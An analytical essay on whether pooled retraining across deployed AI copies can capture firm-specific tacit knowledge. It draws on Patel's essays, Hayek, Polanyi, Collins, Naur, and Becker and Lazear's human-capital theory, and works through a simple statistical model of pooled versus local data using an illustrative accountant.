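# Local tacit knowledge that pooled retraining across AI deployments cannot capture

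## What pooled retraining is, and why local knowledge might escape it

Pooled retraining means training a shared AI model on experience from many of its deployed copies, then sending the update to all of them. Developers can do this because the copies in different organizations (together, the fleet) are the same model, so training can give them all the same lesson. Human professions have no equivalent, so when an accountant in Leeds finds a quicker way to reconcile two ledgers, accountants in Osaka don't automatically learn it.

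The main doubt about pooled retraining concerns local knowledge, which is useful mainly within one organization, team or codebase. Much of it is also tacit, meaning that people use it without having written it down, and some could not put it into words. If skilled work depends heavily on such knowledge, a fleet could accumulate a great deal of experience and its copies would still arrive at each new employer capable but unfamiliar with how work is done there.

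### Weights, context and why a deployed model stays the same

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a modern AI model as a network of nodes arranged in layers, with a number called a weight setting the strength of each connection. During training, the model attempts an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt. Developers first do this with billions or trillions of examples, then fine-tune the model on smaller, selected datasets. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Everything the model can do when a customer first uses it comes from these weights.

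The other place a model can hold information is its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which includes the user's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that came with the request. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the data on which the model trained. Models do learn from what is in the window, and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, gives an example in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025; AGI is AI that could do more or less all the work people do). He was writing with a model passage by passage, and its early suggestions were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it to the model, the next suggestions were good. The model lost that grasp of his style when the session ended.

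A model uses its weights to produce an answer but doesn't change them. Changing them takes a separate computation, with some score to train against, and nobody runs it in ordinary use. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, give the usual reasons: the cost of training equipment, the risk that new training wipes out old abilities, and the need to repeat evaluation and safety tests after every update. (They work for a company that builds memory software for frozen models, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.) *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the tests as the main obstacle. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs all apply to one exact set of weights, and any change to the weights voids them. Developers and customers therefore have good reasons to keep the model fixed, but they could decide otherwise.

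### The steps of pooled retraining

The developer first collects records of what a customer asked for, what the copy did, and what resulted. Even this step requires permission, which some customers refuse.

The next step is scoring. Ordinary work produces some of the scores without extra effort, and Tablan and colleagues list the obvious ones: whether the customer accepted the solution, whether a worker had to edit the AI's draft before sending it, and whether a document passed its compliance checks. Other scores arrive very late. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel points out that it may take months or years to learn whether a business or an election campaign succeeded, and that nobody can replay the episode a thousand times to find out which move mattered. Late scores hinder learning general skills as much as learning anything local, so they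 are a problem for pooled retraining everywhere.

Then the developer updates the weights. One way is reinforcement learning, which makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. Patel also describes a newer method, on-policy self-distillation. The model attempts a problem without a long working session in its context window, and training shifts its predictions, word by word, toward those the same model makes with the whole session in context. This moves what the model learned in the session into its weights without an outside score.

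Finally, the developer tests the new weights and installs them in every copy, including copies at firms that contributed nothing. A few products already run some version of this loop.

Patel is enthusiastic about the prospect. In the June 2025 essay he imagined AI systems that learn while working and merge what all their copies learn, so that a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He thought such a system might become a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms. His objection concerns the obstacles to building it from present models.

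### Patel's argument

Patel guessed that he had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his own office to tidy transcripts and pick clips, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors improved by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but the models stayed at five. He could only rewrite their instructions, which he compared to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away, and giving written notes on her mistakes to the next student, who has never held the instrument.

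A developer can build a skill in once for everybody, so it may seem wasteful for each copy to learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel agreed with this argument for common tools such as web browsers. But he wrote that "people are underrating how much company and context specific skills are required" in most jobs, and that AI systems do not yet have a reliable and economical way to acquire them.

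Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist, who expected AI to take a long time, and an AI researcher. Asked what AI would struggle with, the biologist described a recent task of looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel responded that the cost would add up, because this laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and somebody would have to build another training pipeline for each small task peculiar to the place, whereas a human worker needs none of them.

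The story is weak evidence about macrophages. Patel gives no measurement of how much slide preparation varies, and a model trained on slides from five hundred laboratories might well cope with the next one, since pooled data contains variation between laboratories. A few labelled slides in the context window might close any remaining gap. The story works better as a point about how many such tasks there are. Patel thinks a worker does a hundred things a day that call for judgment and context picked up on the job, and that these differ between people and even from one day to the next. Each might be easy to train for, but paying to train for all of them at every employer would be much harder.

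Later in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicts diminishing returns from deployment. He expects the first thousand AI consultants to each learn a lot and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. This can be reconciled with the claim that jobs are full of company-specific skill if he means returns to the pool. Lessons that help every consultant run out fairly soon, while lessons about one client keep accumulating but never help the rest.

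The June 2026 essay strengthened the argument with a point about data. Patel wrote that what a model needs to know about a particular deployment "simply can't be stuffed into a shared training run", including how the parts of an organization fit together, how to work with its people and systems, and what usually goes wrong. Training separately for each customer is also difficult, because a session that teaches a person plenty may contain far too little data to improve a model's weights. Models learn faster from their context than from training. For Llama 3 70B, an open model, Patel calculated that each token (a word or piece of a word) takes up about 35 million times as much storage in the context as training leaves per token in the weights. Keeping so much information makes learning in context fast, but it also means that an ever-growing context needs a lot of storage.

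Patel claims that current training methods need many examples of the same thing, and that a single workplace offers few. This doesn't make local knowledge unlearnable in principle, and he doesn't say it does. In the same essay he complains that labs waste the tacit organizational knowledge their models come across at work.

### Four obstacles

Patel's phrase about company and context covers several different difficulties, which are easier to tell apart by following one person through them. Imagine Ruth, an accountant in her third year at a firm that imports furniture.

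Some of what Ruth knows has never entered any record. When the warehouse manager says the stock count is finished, he means finished apart from the mezzanine, so she waits a day before posting the figures. Nobody told her this; she learned it by getting it wrong twice in her first year. A developer that collected every file the firm owns would not find the rule, so pooled retraining fails at the collection stage. How often that happens depends partly on how people work. If Ruth posts her entries through an AI assistant, the one-day delay leaves a record, and a system with data from enough month-ends could infer the rule.

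Her month-end checklist, by contrast, is written down, in four pages on a shared drive. It stays out of the pool only because the firm's contract with its AI supplier forbids training on company documents, and a different contract would remove that obstacle. Tablan and colleagues treat it as normal that organizations own internal knowledge no general model was trained on, and that some must host the model themselves to keep control of their data. Withheld knowledge also isn't always local. The firm would guard a clever way of hedging its shipping costs, for example, precisely because competitors could use it.

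Suppose the firm shares all its data. It uses account 7310 for trade fair freight because someone set it up oddly in 2019 and the auditors preferred to keep it consistent. Another customer uses 7310 for staff meals. If retraining teaches the shared model Ruth's usage, the model will make mistakes at the other firm (interference) unless it also learns to tell the two firms apart. It could learn that, but the lesson benefits one customer, and the evidence for it is a few dozen entries among millions of records. Patel's worry about shared training runs fits this case best, and this is the only one of the four cases in which sharing more data does not help.

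The remaining problem is that a model's information goes out of date. In March the finance director lowers the sum above which a payment needs two signatures. Ruth reads the email and complies that afternoon. A model trained on records up to January and released in April will apply the old limit, and may do worse than a model that never saw the firm's records and had to ask. Faster retraining reduces this problem. Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is a conversation recorded in September with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who all work at AI companies. According to 张's Chinese report on it, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, the three expect the gap between new versions to fall from about three months to a week, then a day, then an hour. Hourly updates would have caught the finance director's email by evening, but they would not have helped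 with the mezzanine.

### The remedies, and what would settle the matter

Customers and developers can give a model local knowledge without adding it to the pool in three ways. Retrieval searches a store of documents and puts the relevant passages in the context window, so the model gets Ruth's checklist and the March email when it needs them. A memory system saves notes from past work for use in later work without changing the weights, and could put the mezzanine rule in writing for the first time. Training on one customer's data changes the weights for that customer alone, through a separate fine-tuned copy or a small set of added weights.

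Patel accepts that a humanlike AI worker could read a company's entire message history and shared files in minutes, but he distrusts notes. A coding assistant he used would undo an optimization they had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it. Training a model for a single firm also has drawbacks. O'Neill, in the same Chinese report, says that after hundreds of small updates, both fine-tuning on examples and self-distillation make the model lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge. Other writers, including Zvi Mowshowitz in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, think better use of these same tools would solve most of the problem.

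We can measure whether they do. The local residual is the part of good performance in one organization that general skill does not supply. For Ruth, it is the gap between her performance and that of an equally able accountant on his first morning at the firm. If Patel is right, this residual is large and more pooling will not remove it. It would count in his favor if copies of a model, after retraining on data from more and more customers, improved at accounting everywhere but levelled off well short of people like Ruth, and if retrieval, notes and customer-specific training failed to make up the difference. It would count against him if a fresh copy with no access to the firm's records did her job as well as she does, since the residual would then be small.

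In a third possible outcome, a copy starts far behind Ruth but catches up within weeks by reading the firm's files and keeping notes. Pooled retraining would still have missed the local knowledge, as Patel says it must, but the firm could automate her job anyway, so the argument would lose most of its economic importance.

Patel's test is whether an AI video editor would, after six months on the job, understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a person would. He has since moved his forecast sharply, to superintelligence by 2030, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still said that OpenAI's GPT-6 can't be his video editor. That is one employer's impression, and he reported no scores.

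An AI assistant may do better at Ruth's firm this year than last only because it is a newer model. To rule this out, a tester can score the same system with and without its accumulated experience and take the difference as the gain. Even a large gain may not come from local knowledge. To find out, the tester can give the copy at Ruth's firm the notes that another copy built up elsewhere. If those notes help as much as its own, they contain general accounting skill, which pooled retraining could have supplied.

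## Theories of tacit and firm-specific knowledge

Economists and philosophers have long argued about knowledge that stays in one place. Most of the classic examples are either local or tacit but not both, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The difference matters a good deal for what pooled retraining can capture.

### Circumstances of time and place

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central planning. Hayek granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge available, but he thought it could never have "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or where to find surplus stock if a delivery fails. One of his examples is the shipper who earns his living by using empty space on half-filled tramp steamers.

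Hayek gave two reasons why planners cannot collect this knowledge. First, they work from statistics, which must lump together things that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may determine the right decision. Second, circumstances keep changing. A factory keeps running because people make new arrangements every day, such as turning to another supplier when one fails, and a central board would learn of these changes too late. He concluded that planners must leave these decisions to the "man on the spot".

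The argument from statistics is weaker now that a firm's software can record every sale with its place and time, so nobody has to average away the details before sending them to the center. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) suggests that Walmart's analysts, with detailed sales data from every store, can now know more than the local shopkeeper about half-empty trucks or a customer's taste in ice cream.

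The argument from change holds up better. The space free on a steamer today, like the finance director's new payment limit, is too recent to be in a model's weights. But a copy of the model in the shipping office can look it up, and nothing in Hayek's essay implies that the copy would use the information worse than a clerk. The knowledge Hayek describes is local and goes stale quickly, but people can mostly state it, as a shipper could tell a newcomer about a half-empty steamer in one sentence. So although his essay gives good grounds for doubting that weights could hold everything a firm needs, it gives only weak grounds for doubting that a copy could find and use the rest by reading the firm's records.

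He also wrote that people spend a large part of their working lives learning particular jobs after their theoretical training. He offered no measurement of this, and much of what people learn in one job would be useful in the next.

### What people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier essay *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains the idea more fully, distinguishing between attending to a thing and relying on it while attending to something else. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat he loses the stroke. Polanyi held that nobody can attend to a thing and rely on it in this way at the same moment, so while we use our knowledge of the details to grasp the whole, we are poorly placed to say what the details are.

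Polanyi thought recognition worked in the same way. The British police kept a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but they still needed other clues to identify a person. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognized the man only after seeing a film of him walking about. Polanyi also cited an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, yet named the wrong ones when questioned.

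Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words, because instruction always leaves a gap that pupils close by their own effort. In closing it, they discover something the teacher could not say.

Tacit knowledge regularly passes between people by example. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes Polanyi's view that an apprentice who watches and copies a master picks up rules the master does not know he follows. Most of Polanyi's own cases are also general skills, such as swimming or recognizing a disease, which people keep when they move to another town or hospital.

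Programmers who automate work by writing rules get stuck on such skills because nobody can state the rules. Economists call this obstacle Polanyi's paradox, after the title of a 2014 paper by David Autor. Machine learning avoids it by learning from examples. A developer can train a model to recognize faces from labeled photographs, without anyone stating what distinguishes one face from another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that machines now match or beat people on some tests of vision and language, and that systems can extract experts' working habits from transcripts of their work and recordings of their eye movements.

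The reply holds only where somebody has recorded examples that contain whatever the expert relied on. Fuchs needed to see the man walk, and a model given only the still photographs would have lacked that clue. Suppose Ruth, the accountant at the furniture importer, can tell from the warehouse manager's voice whether to trust this month's stock count. A model could not learn to do this from her ledger entries, however many it was trained on. There must also be enough examples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that systems trained on past data can fail in rare situations and that people often generalize better from a few cases, though they expect this human advantage to shrink.

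### Which tacit knowledge leaves examples behind

The sociologist Harry Collins thought Polanyi had grouped very different things under one heading. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he sorted tacit knowledge by the reason nobody has made it explicit.

Collins's relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because of how people deal with one another. They could state it, but they are guarding it, or they assume that everybody knows it, or they have not noticed that it matters. Collins had seen this in the 1970s among physicists trying to build a new type of laser, who could not do it from published papers without contact with people who had already built one. Ruth's mezzanine rule is knowledge of this kind. Her delayed postings may leave examples of it, but asking would be easier than training. A newcomer who asked the manager what he meant by a finished count would learn the rule within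 hours, but newcomers have no reason to ask.

Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the limits of human bodies and brains. A physicist can write down how a bicycle stays up, but no rider can apply the formula fast enough. Cameras and sensors can record many examples of such skills, as they do for self-driving cars. Little of this knowledge is local, apart from exceptions such as knowing the quirks of one old machine, and it hardly matters in office work.

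Collective tacit knowledge, the strongest of Collins's kinds, belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in it. Riding a bicycle in traffic, for example, depends on conventions about eye contact and giving way that differ from city to city. Collins thought nobody knew how to build a machine that had such knowledge, and everyday language was one of his main cases. Language models have since become fluent by learning from the enormous amount of text that social life produces, which is full of examples of what counts as polite, relevant or funny.

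A firm has its own conventions, however. Ruth knows how blunt she can be with the finance director, and that a "quick question" from the auditors will take up her afternoon. Only a few hundred messages may show these conventions, because the other exchanges were spoken, and some of the conventions will change when a new finance director arrives. So the knowledge that Collins considered hardest for machines leaves the most examples across a whole society and rather few within one company. In his scheme, pooled retraining is most likely to miss the conventions of a small group.

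### Why documents might not replace the programmers

Software teams are small groups of this sort. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Naur (1985) argued that the main thing programmers produce is their own understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur considered documentation secondary.

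In one of his two cases, a group that had written a good compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) helped a second group extend it for a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full annotated code and extensive written discussion of the design. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler and would have wrecked its structure. The first group spotted these at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

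The other case was a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The producer's fault-finders, who had worked on it since the design stage, relied on their memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and full guidance but kept running into problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

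Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs, and that nobody can re-establish the theory from the documents alone. He advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. He argued that changing a program well requires seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and that such resemblances can't be reduced to rules, just as the resemblance between two faces or two tunes can't.

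The reply about learning from examples applies to Naur as much as to Polanyi, and systems that learn this way now recognize both faces and tunes. A reader may also be able to rebuild an understanding from a text even if nobody can express that understanding as rules. Naur partly conceded this when he wrote that reviving a program's theory would be costly and might produce a theory different from the original. In the compiler case, the documents discussed the neglected facilities at length, so the second group had the information and did not use it. That may be evidence about how people read long documents more than about what documents can contain. Naur's evidence is also thin, since he had no controlled experiments to support his view, though he complained that nobody had tested programming methods that way.

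The factory system's length could still be an obstacle for an AI reader. At roughly ten tokens a line, it would be about two million tokens, twice the upper end of the range Brynjolfsson and Hitzig gave for context windows in 2025.

Naur's point about reasons holds up better. Programmers who hold the theory of a program know why each part is as it is, but the code seldom records the alternatives they rejected. Patel's coding assistant had a small version of this problem when it undid an optimization after its notes had lost the reason for it. Ruth's ledger has the same gap. It records trade fair freight in account 7310 but not that the auditors want it kept there.

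### General skills in unusual proportions

None of these writers estimated how much of a worker's value depends on knowledge of one place. Labor economists approached that question through training and pay. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, defined general training as training useful in many firms. For example, a machinist trained in the army can later work in a steel or aircraft firm. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Becker's examples of specific training include training astronauts and missile crews, and familiarizing new staff with an organization.

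He used the distinction to work out who pays. Workers pay for general training, by accepting lower wages while they learn, because it will raise their pay at any employer. With specific training the firm loses its outlay if the worker quits, and the worker loses his if the firm dismisses him, so they share the cost. For training given in the first period, Becker wrote the starting wage as

W = MP′ − (1 − a)C

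where MP′ is what the worker could have produced without spending time on training, C is the full cost of the training, and a is the share of the return that goes to the firm. If the training is completely general, a is zero and the worker bears the whole cost.

Customers of an AI developer face a similar calculation. A copy of a model will not quit, so a firm that pays to train it in the firm's own ways runs less risk than Becker's employer did, but it has little reason to pay for general lessons that pooled retraining will pass to its competitors. The parallel with people is imperfect because employers do sometimes fund general training. One explanation, offered in *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002), is that the chance to provide specific training makes it worthwhile for an employer to invest in general skills as well.

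Becker also noticed that specificity depends on the market. If an employer faced no competition for its workers, practically all of its training would count as specific. A skill can therefore be firm-specific in his sense even if nothing about it is unique to the firm.

Lazear's *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (2003) builds a theory on this possibility. Lazear complained that teachers of labor economics always use the same examples of firm-specific skill, such as knowing where the restrooms are and whom to ask to get something done. Many wage studies had found that time with one employer raised pay by almost as much as general work experience did, and he did not believe that such knowledge could be worth so much.

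He proposed that every skill is general but that firms need skills in different proportions. His example was a Silicon Valley start-up selling tax software, whose managers had to know some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Many firms want each of these, but hardly any other firm wants all three in the same amounts. With two skills, A and B, a worker's potential earnings at firm i are

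yᵢ = λᵢA + (1 − λᵢ)B

where λᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to skill A.

Suppose Ruth's furniture importer gives 0.8 of the weight to bookkeeping and 0.2 to customs rules, while a customs broker across town does the reverse. Ruth scores 10 in bookkeeping and 4 in customs rules, and Omar, who works at the broker, has the opposite scores. An imaginary AI model scores 10 in both. Treating the formula as a measure of output gives these results:

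| | Bookkeeping | Customs rules | Output at the importer | Output at the broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Omar | 4 | 10 | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| AI model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If Ruth changes jobs, her output falls by 3.6, or about 40 percent. An economist looking at her pay might conclude that she had lost a lot of firm-specific skill, though every skill in the example is useful to more than one firm. In Lazear's model, the loss from a move is (λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B), the difference in the firms' weights times the difference in the worker's skills. The AI model is equally good at both skills, so it loses no output by moving, and on its first day it does better than either employee.

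Learning is costly, so workers who expect to stay learn what their present employer needs and end up with lopsided skills. A developer that trains a single model for all its customers has much less reason to choose among skills. If Lazear is right, the measured losses of people who change jobs overstate what a broadly skilled model would lack, and pooled retraining would leave such a model with only a small gap in local knowledge.

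Lazear's theory can represent truly local knowledge as a further skill with a positive weight at one firm and zero weight everywhere else. If knowing about the mezzanine, account 7310 and the rest adds 1 point to Ruth's output, she reaches 9.8 and the newly arrived model still outperforms her. If it adds 3 points, she reaches 11.8 and outperforms the model by a wide margin. Lazear called this case "special, but unrealistic". He accepted that every firm has some unique features, but thought they were very unlikely to matter as much as all the skills that firms have in common.

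His own simulation gives some reason for doubt. For workers with a 90 percent chance of staying, he found that time with one employer could affect pay 0.9 times as much as general experience, but only when every firm put its whole weight on a single skill, unlike the tax software start-up. When he spread the firms' weights evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio was 0.3. Unless firms differ very sharply, unusual mixtures of general skill explain only part of the pay pattern that puzzled him. Local knowledge might account for some of the rest, as might pay that rises with seniority for other reasons, or bias in the wage studies, which economists were already disputing.

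The formula also leaves out the work of discovering what a firm wants. In Lazear's model, a worker's skills automatically contribute in the right proportions. At a real firm, somebody has to find out that customs questions come up only in the spring, or that the finance director cares more about cash than about profit. An AI model with every general skill would still need to learn λ for each new employer, which might take anywhere from a morning to a year. This learning is much of what Patel means by context.

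### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens once AI can extract local knowledge and store it in a file. They turn Hayek's argument into a model of a company with a headquarters and two local managers, each running a café, for example. Each manager knows the neighborhood, and the café is worthless to anyone who doesn't. While that knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, the business does better if the managers own their cafés, because ownership gives them a stronger reason to keep learning.

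If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the café. Central ownership is then certain to be better when coordination multiplies the value of a manager's investment by more than 1 + 3α, where α is the share of that value the manager could realize alone. If α is 0.2, this threshold is 1.6.

The result depends on the model's assumption that the knowledge is transferable. As evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list what AI systems can already do and describe how earlier software took decisions away from local managers. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system with live forecasts of customer traffic to decide when each store should mix dough and which varieties it should promote. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also show that American retailing has become much more concentrated since the 1970s. That fits their theory, but chains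 could have grown for many reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge.

Even if they are right, the knowledge in their model moves from a café to the head office of the same chain. The chain has no obvious reason to let its AI supplier pass that knowledge on to rivals. Once local knowledge is in a file, the chain's own copies of the AI can retrieve it, so it matters much less whether it enters a shared training run.

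In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their work, Goldfarb objected that tacit knowledge is often at headquarters. In a franchise, the head office has the skill in marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already sets out many local decisions. He thought AI could therefore help a restaurant owner forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

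Goldfarb uses the franchise to discuss who will hold power in the economy, but it also reverses the usual worry about pooled retraining. Skill at forecasting demand is hard to put into words but much the same across chains, so a model could learn it from many customers. The local knowledge is in the manual, which a copy of the model can read when it is deployed there. Goldfarb doesn't estimate how many workplaces are like this, and the result would be the opposite in a firm that never wrote down its important local knowledge.

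## A statistical model of what pooling can and cannot learn

Before a copy arrives at a new firm, pooled retraining can do some of the discovery that Lazear's formula leaves out. How much depends on how widely firms differ and how noisy the evidence from each one is. The standard statistical model of this trade-off is simple enough to work through by hand. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, write the model as a shared part plus a departure for each unit, where a unit can be a patient, a hospital or a user of a language model.

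### A common practice and local departures

Suppose Ruth, the accountant at the furniture importer, has to decide how many days to hold the books open each month for late supplier invoices. Let the right number at firm f be

m + d_f

Here m is the average across all firms, and d_f is firm f's departure from it. The departures average zero and have variance T. Each month-end gives one noisy observation of the right number for firm f, m + d_f. The noise has variance S and comes from events such as a supplier falling ill or a bank holiday.

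If T = 1 and S = 4, in squared days, a firm's right number typically differs from the average by one day, while an estimate from a single month is typically off from that firm's right number by two days.

Suppose a developer pools unlimited month-ends from an unlimited number of firms and trains a model that cannot tell which firm it is working for. The noise and the departures both average out, so the model learns m exactly. At Ruth's firm it predicts m and misses by d_f, so its expected squared error is T, or 1. More data cannot reduce this error, because it comes from a real difference between firms.

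Pooling approaches that limit quickly. If F firms contribute, each with plenty of data, the estimate of m has an expected squared error of T/F, and the total error at a new firm is T(1 + 1/F). That is 1.1T with ten firms and 1.001T with a thousand, which is consistent with Patel's prediction of diminishing returns from deployment.

A copy that ignored the pool and averaged n month-ends at Ruth's firm would have an error of S/n, which is 4 after one month. It would need four months to match pooling.

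The best method uses both sources. It starts from m and moves a fraction n/(n + S/T) of the way toward the firm's own average. When sources of evidence are independent, the reciprocals of their variances add up. The pool contributes 1/T and each local observation contributes 1/S, so the expected squared error is

1/(1/T + n/S)

With T = 1 and S = 4, this combination reaches 0.5 after 4 local observations and 0.2 after 16, while pooling alone stays at 1.

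| Local observations | Local data alone | Combination, T = 1 | Combination, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no estimate | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.071 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.05 |

In the last column, firms are much more alike, with T = 0.1. Pooling alone then has an error of 0.1, and matching that with local data alone takes 40 month-ends, or more than three years. In general, knowing m is worth S/T local observations. So pooling helps little in a job when T is large relative to S for the practices that matter in that job, which may be true of only some of Ruth's tasks.

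Measured results are mixed. *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR* (2026) compared small add-on sets of weights for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, trained on either pooled recordings or a single group's recordings. On the hardest tenth of the material, the pooled versions improved the tiny, small and medium Whisper models by 11 to 32 percent more than the group-specific versions did. Pooling also did better in most comparisons on easier material. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), however, cites gains of 15 to 30 percent from personalizing models on LaMP, a benchmark that uses individual users' histories. A personalized language model still starts from shared weights, so the LaMP result supports combining pooled and local data over pooling alone, but it is not evidence for using local data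 alone.

### Learning how firms differ

So far, the model has taken only the average, m, from the pooled data. A fleet could learn much more than that, which is the best objection to a pessimistic reading of the model.

Computing the combination requires T and S, because their ratio determines how far a copy should move toward a few local examples. A firm cannot estimate T from its own records, because T describes differences between firms. A developer with data from many firms can estimate it, so pooled data can improve how a copy learns at a firm even when the data include nothing about that firm.

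Language models seem able to learn this kind of weighting in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats learning from examples in the context window as Bayesian inference. The model learns the updating rule in pretraining, then applies it to each new set of examples without changing its weights. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for a very simple model. After training on a modest number of small prediction problems, each with its own hidden rule, the model did nearly as well on new problems as the best possible method. That method is ridge regression with the right setting, which is the general form of the partial move from m described above.

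The variety of the training problems matters, however. In similar experiments, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) found that models trained on too few distinct problems did very well on those problems and poorly on new ones. Models began to do well on new problems somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 training problems. This suggests that a fleet with a narrow customer base could learn its customers' habits without learning to adapt to a new customer, though the problems were artificial, so the range does not show how many customers a fleet would need.

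A copy can also adapt without seeing any correct answers. In *Context is Environment* (2023), Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues gave a model unlabeled examples from a new setting as they arrived, and its predictions there improved significantly. The equivalent at Ruth's firm would be a copy reading past invoices before anyone had told it how to treat them.

The reply is strongest when firms' documents enter the pool alongside their practices, because the model can then learn to predict d_f from the documents. Supplier contracts list billing dates, for instance, and a model trained on thousands of firms' contracts and month-ends could estimate from Ruth's contracts how late her invoices will arrive. Suppose documents explain 80 percent of the variation between firms. With T = 1, the remaining variance is 0.2, so a copy that has read a firm's documents has an error of 0.2 before its first local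 month-end. Without the documents, a copy needed 16 local observations to reach that error.

If documents explain a share r of the variation, reading them is worth (S/T) × r/(1 − r) local observations. With the same T and S, that is 4 observations when r is 50 percent, 16 when it is 80 percent and 76 when it is 95 percent. The 80 percent figure is only an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it.

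Some practices don't show up in any document. A fleet of AI copies might learn from hundreds of warehouses that a "finished" stock count often isn't quite finished, and one of them could then ask the warehouse manager what he had left out. But it would still need him to say that he hadn't counted the mezzanine.

The other remaining difficulty is a firm unlike any in the pool, where a prediction from documents can be worse than no prediction. Suppose a copy predicts from the contracts that Ruth's firm needs one day more than average, but it actually needs one day less. The copy's squared error starts at 4, whereas answering m would have given 1. The copy also learns slowly because it assumes a remaining variance of only 0.2. After 16 month-ends its expected squared error is still about 1.3, compared with 0.2 for a copy that started from m.

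Developers can guard against some of this. In *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023) summarized a set of examples from each new environment and measured how far the summary was from the summaries seen in training. A large distance reliably marked an environment as unfamiliar, and the system could then switch to a more cautious model. A copy with a similar check could tell Ruth that her firm looked unusual and rely less on its first guess. The check would miss a firm with unusual habits but ordinary-looking documents.

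### One set of weights and two right answers

The floor of T applies to a model that cannot tell which firm it is working for. Copies of a model with the same weights give the same answer, or the same probabilities of different answers, when they get the same input. Suppose Ruth asks her copy what belongs in account 7310, and a bookkeeper at the customer that uses 7310 for staff meals types the same words, with nothing else in either context window. Retraining on both firms' records can change which firm gets the wrong answer, but it cannot make the answer reliably right for both.

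What the shared model learns depends on the training method. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies training on human feedback when the model's input omits something that affects the feedback, such as who gave it. If the developer fits people's numerical scores by least squares, the model learns the average score. If people instead choose between pairs of answers, which is the usual method, the model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

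Borda count can fail to choose the answer that most firms like best. Suppose 60 percent of firms prefer short month-end reports to medium ones, and medium to long. The other 40 percent prefer medium to long, and long to short. The short report beats each alternative at 60 percent of firms, so it scores 0.6. The medium report beats the short one at 40 percent of firms and the long one at all of them, which averages to a score of 0.7. The shared model will therefore send every firm medium reports. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same criticism of today's widely used training methods.

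The solution is to include information in the input that distinguishes the firms. The customer's name would work if the model had trained on enough of that customer's records to associate practices with the name. A page of last month's ledger might work even without training on that customer's records. With that information, shared weights can in principle hold both uses of account 7310, but whether a real model keeps them separate would have to be tested by measuring how much the things it has learned interfere with each other.

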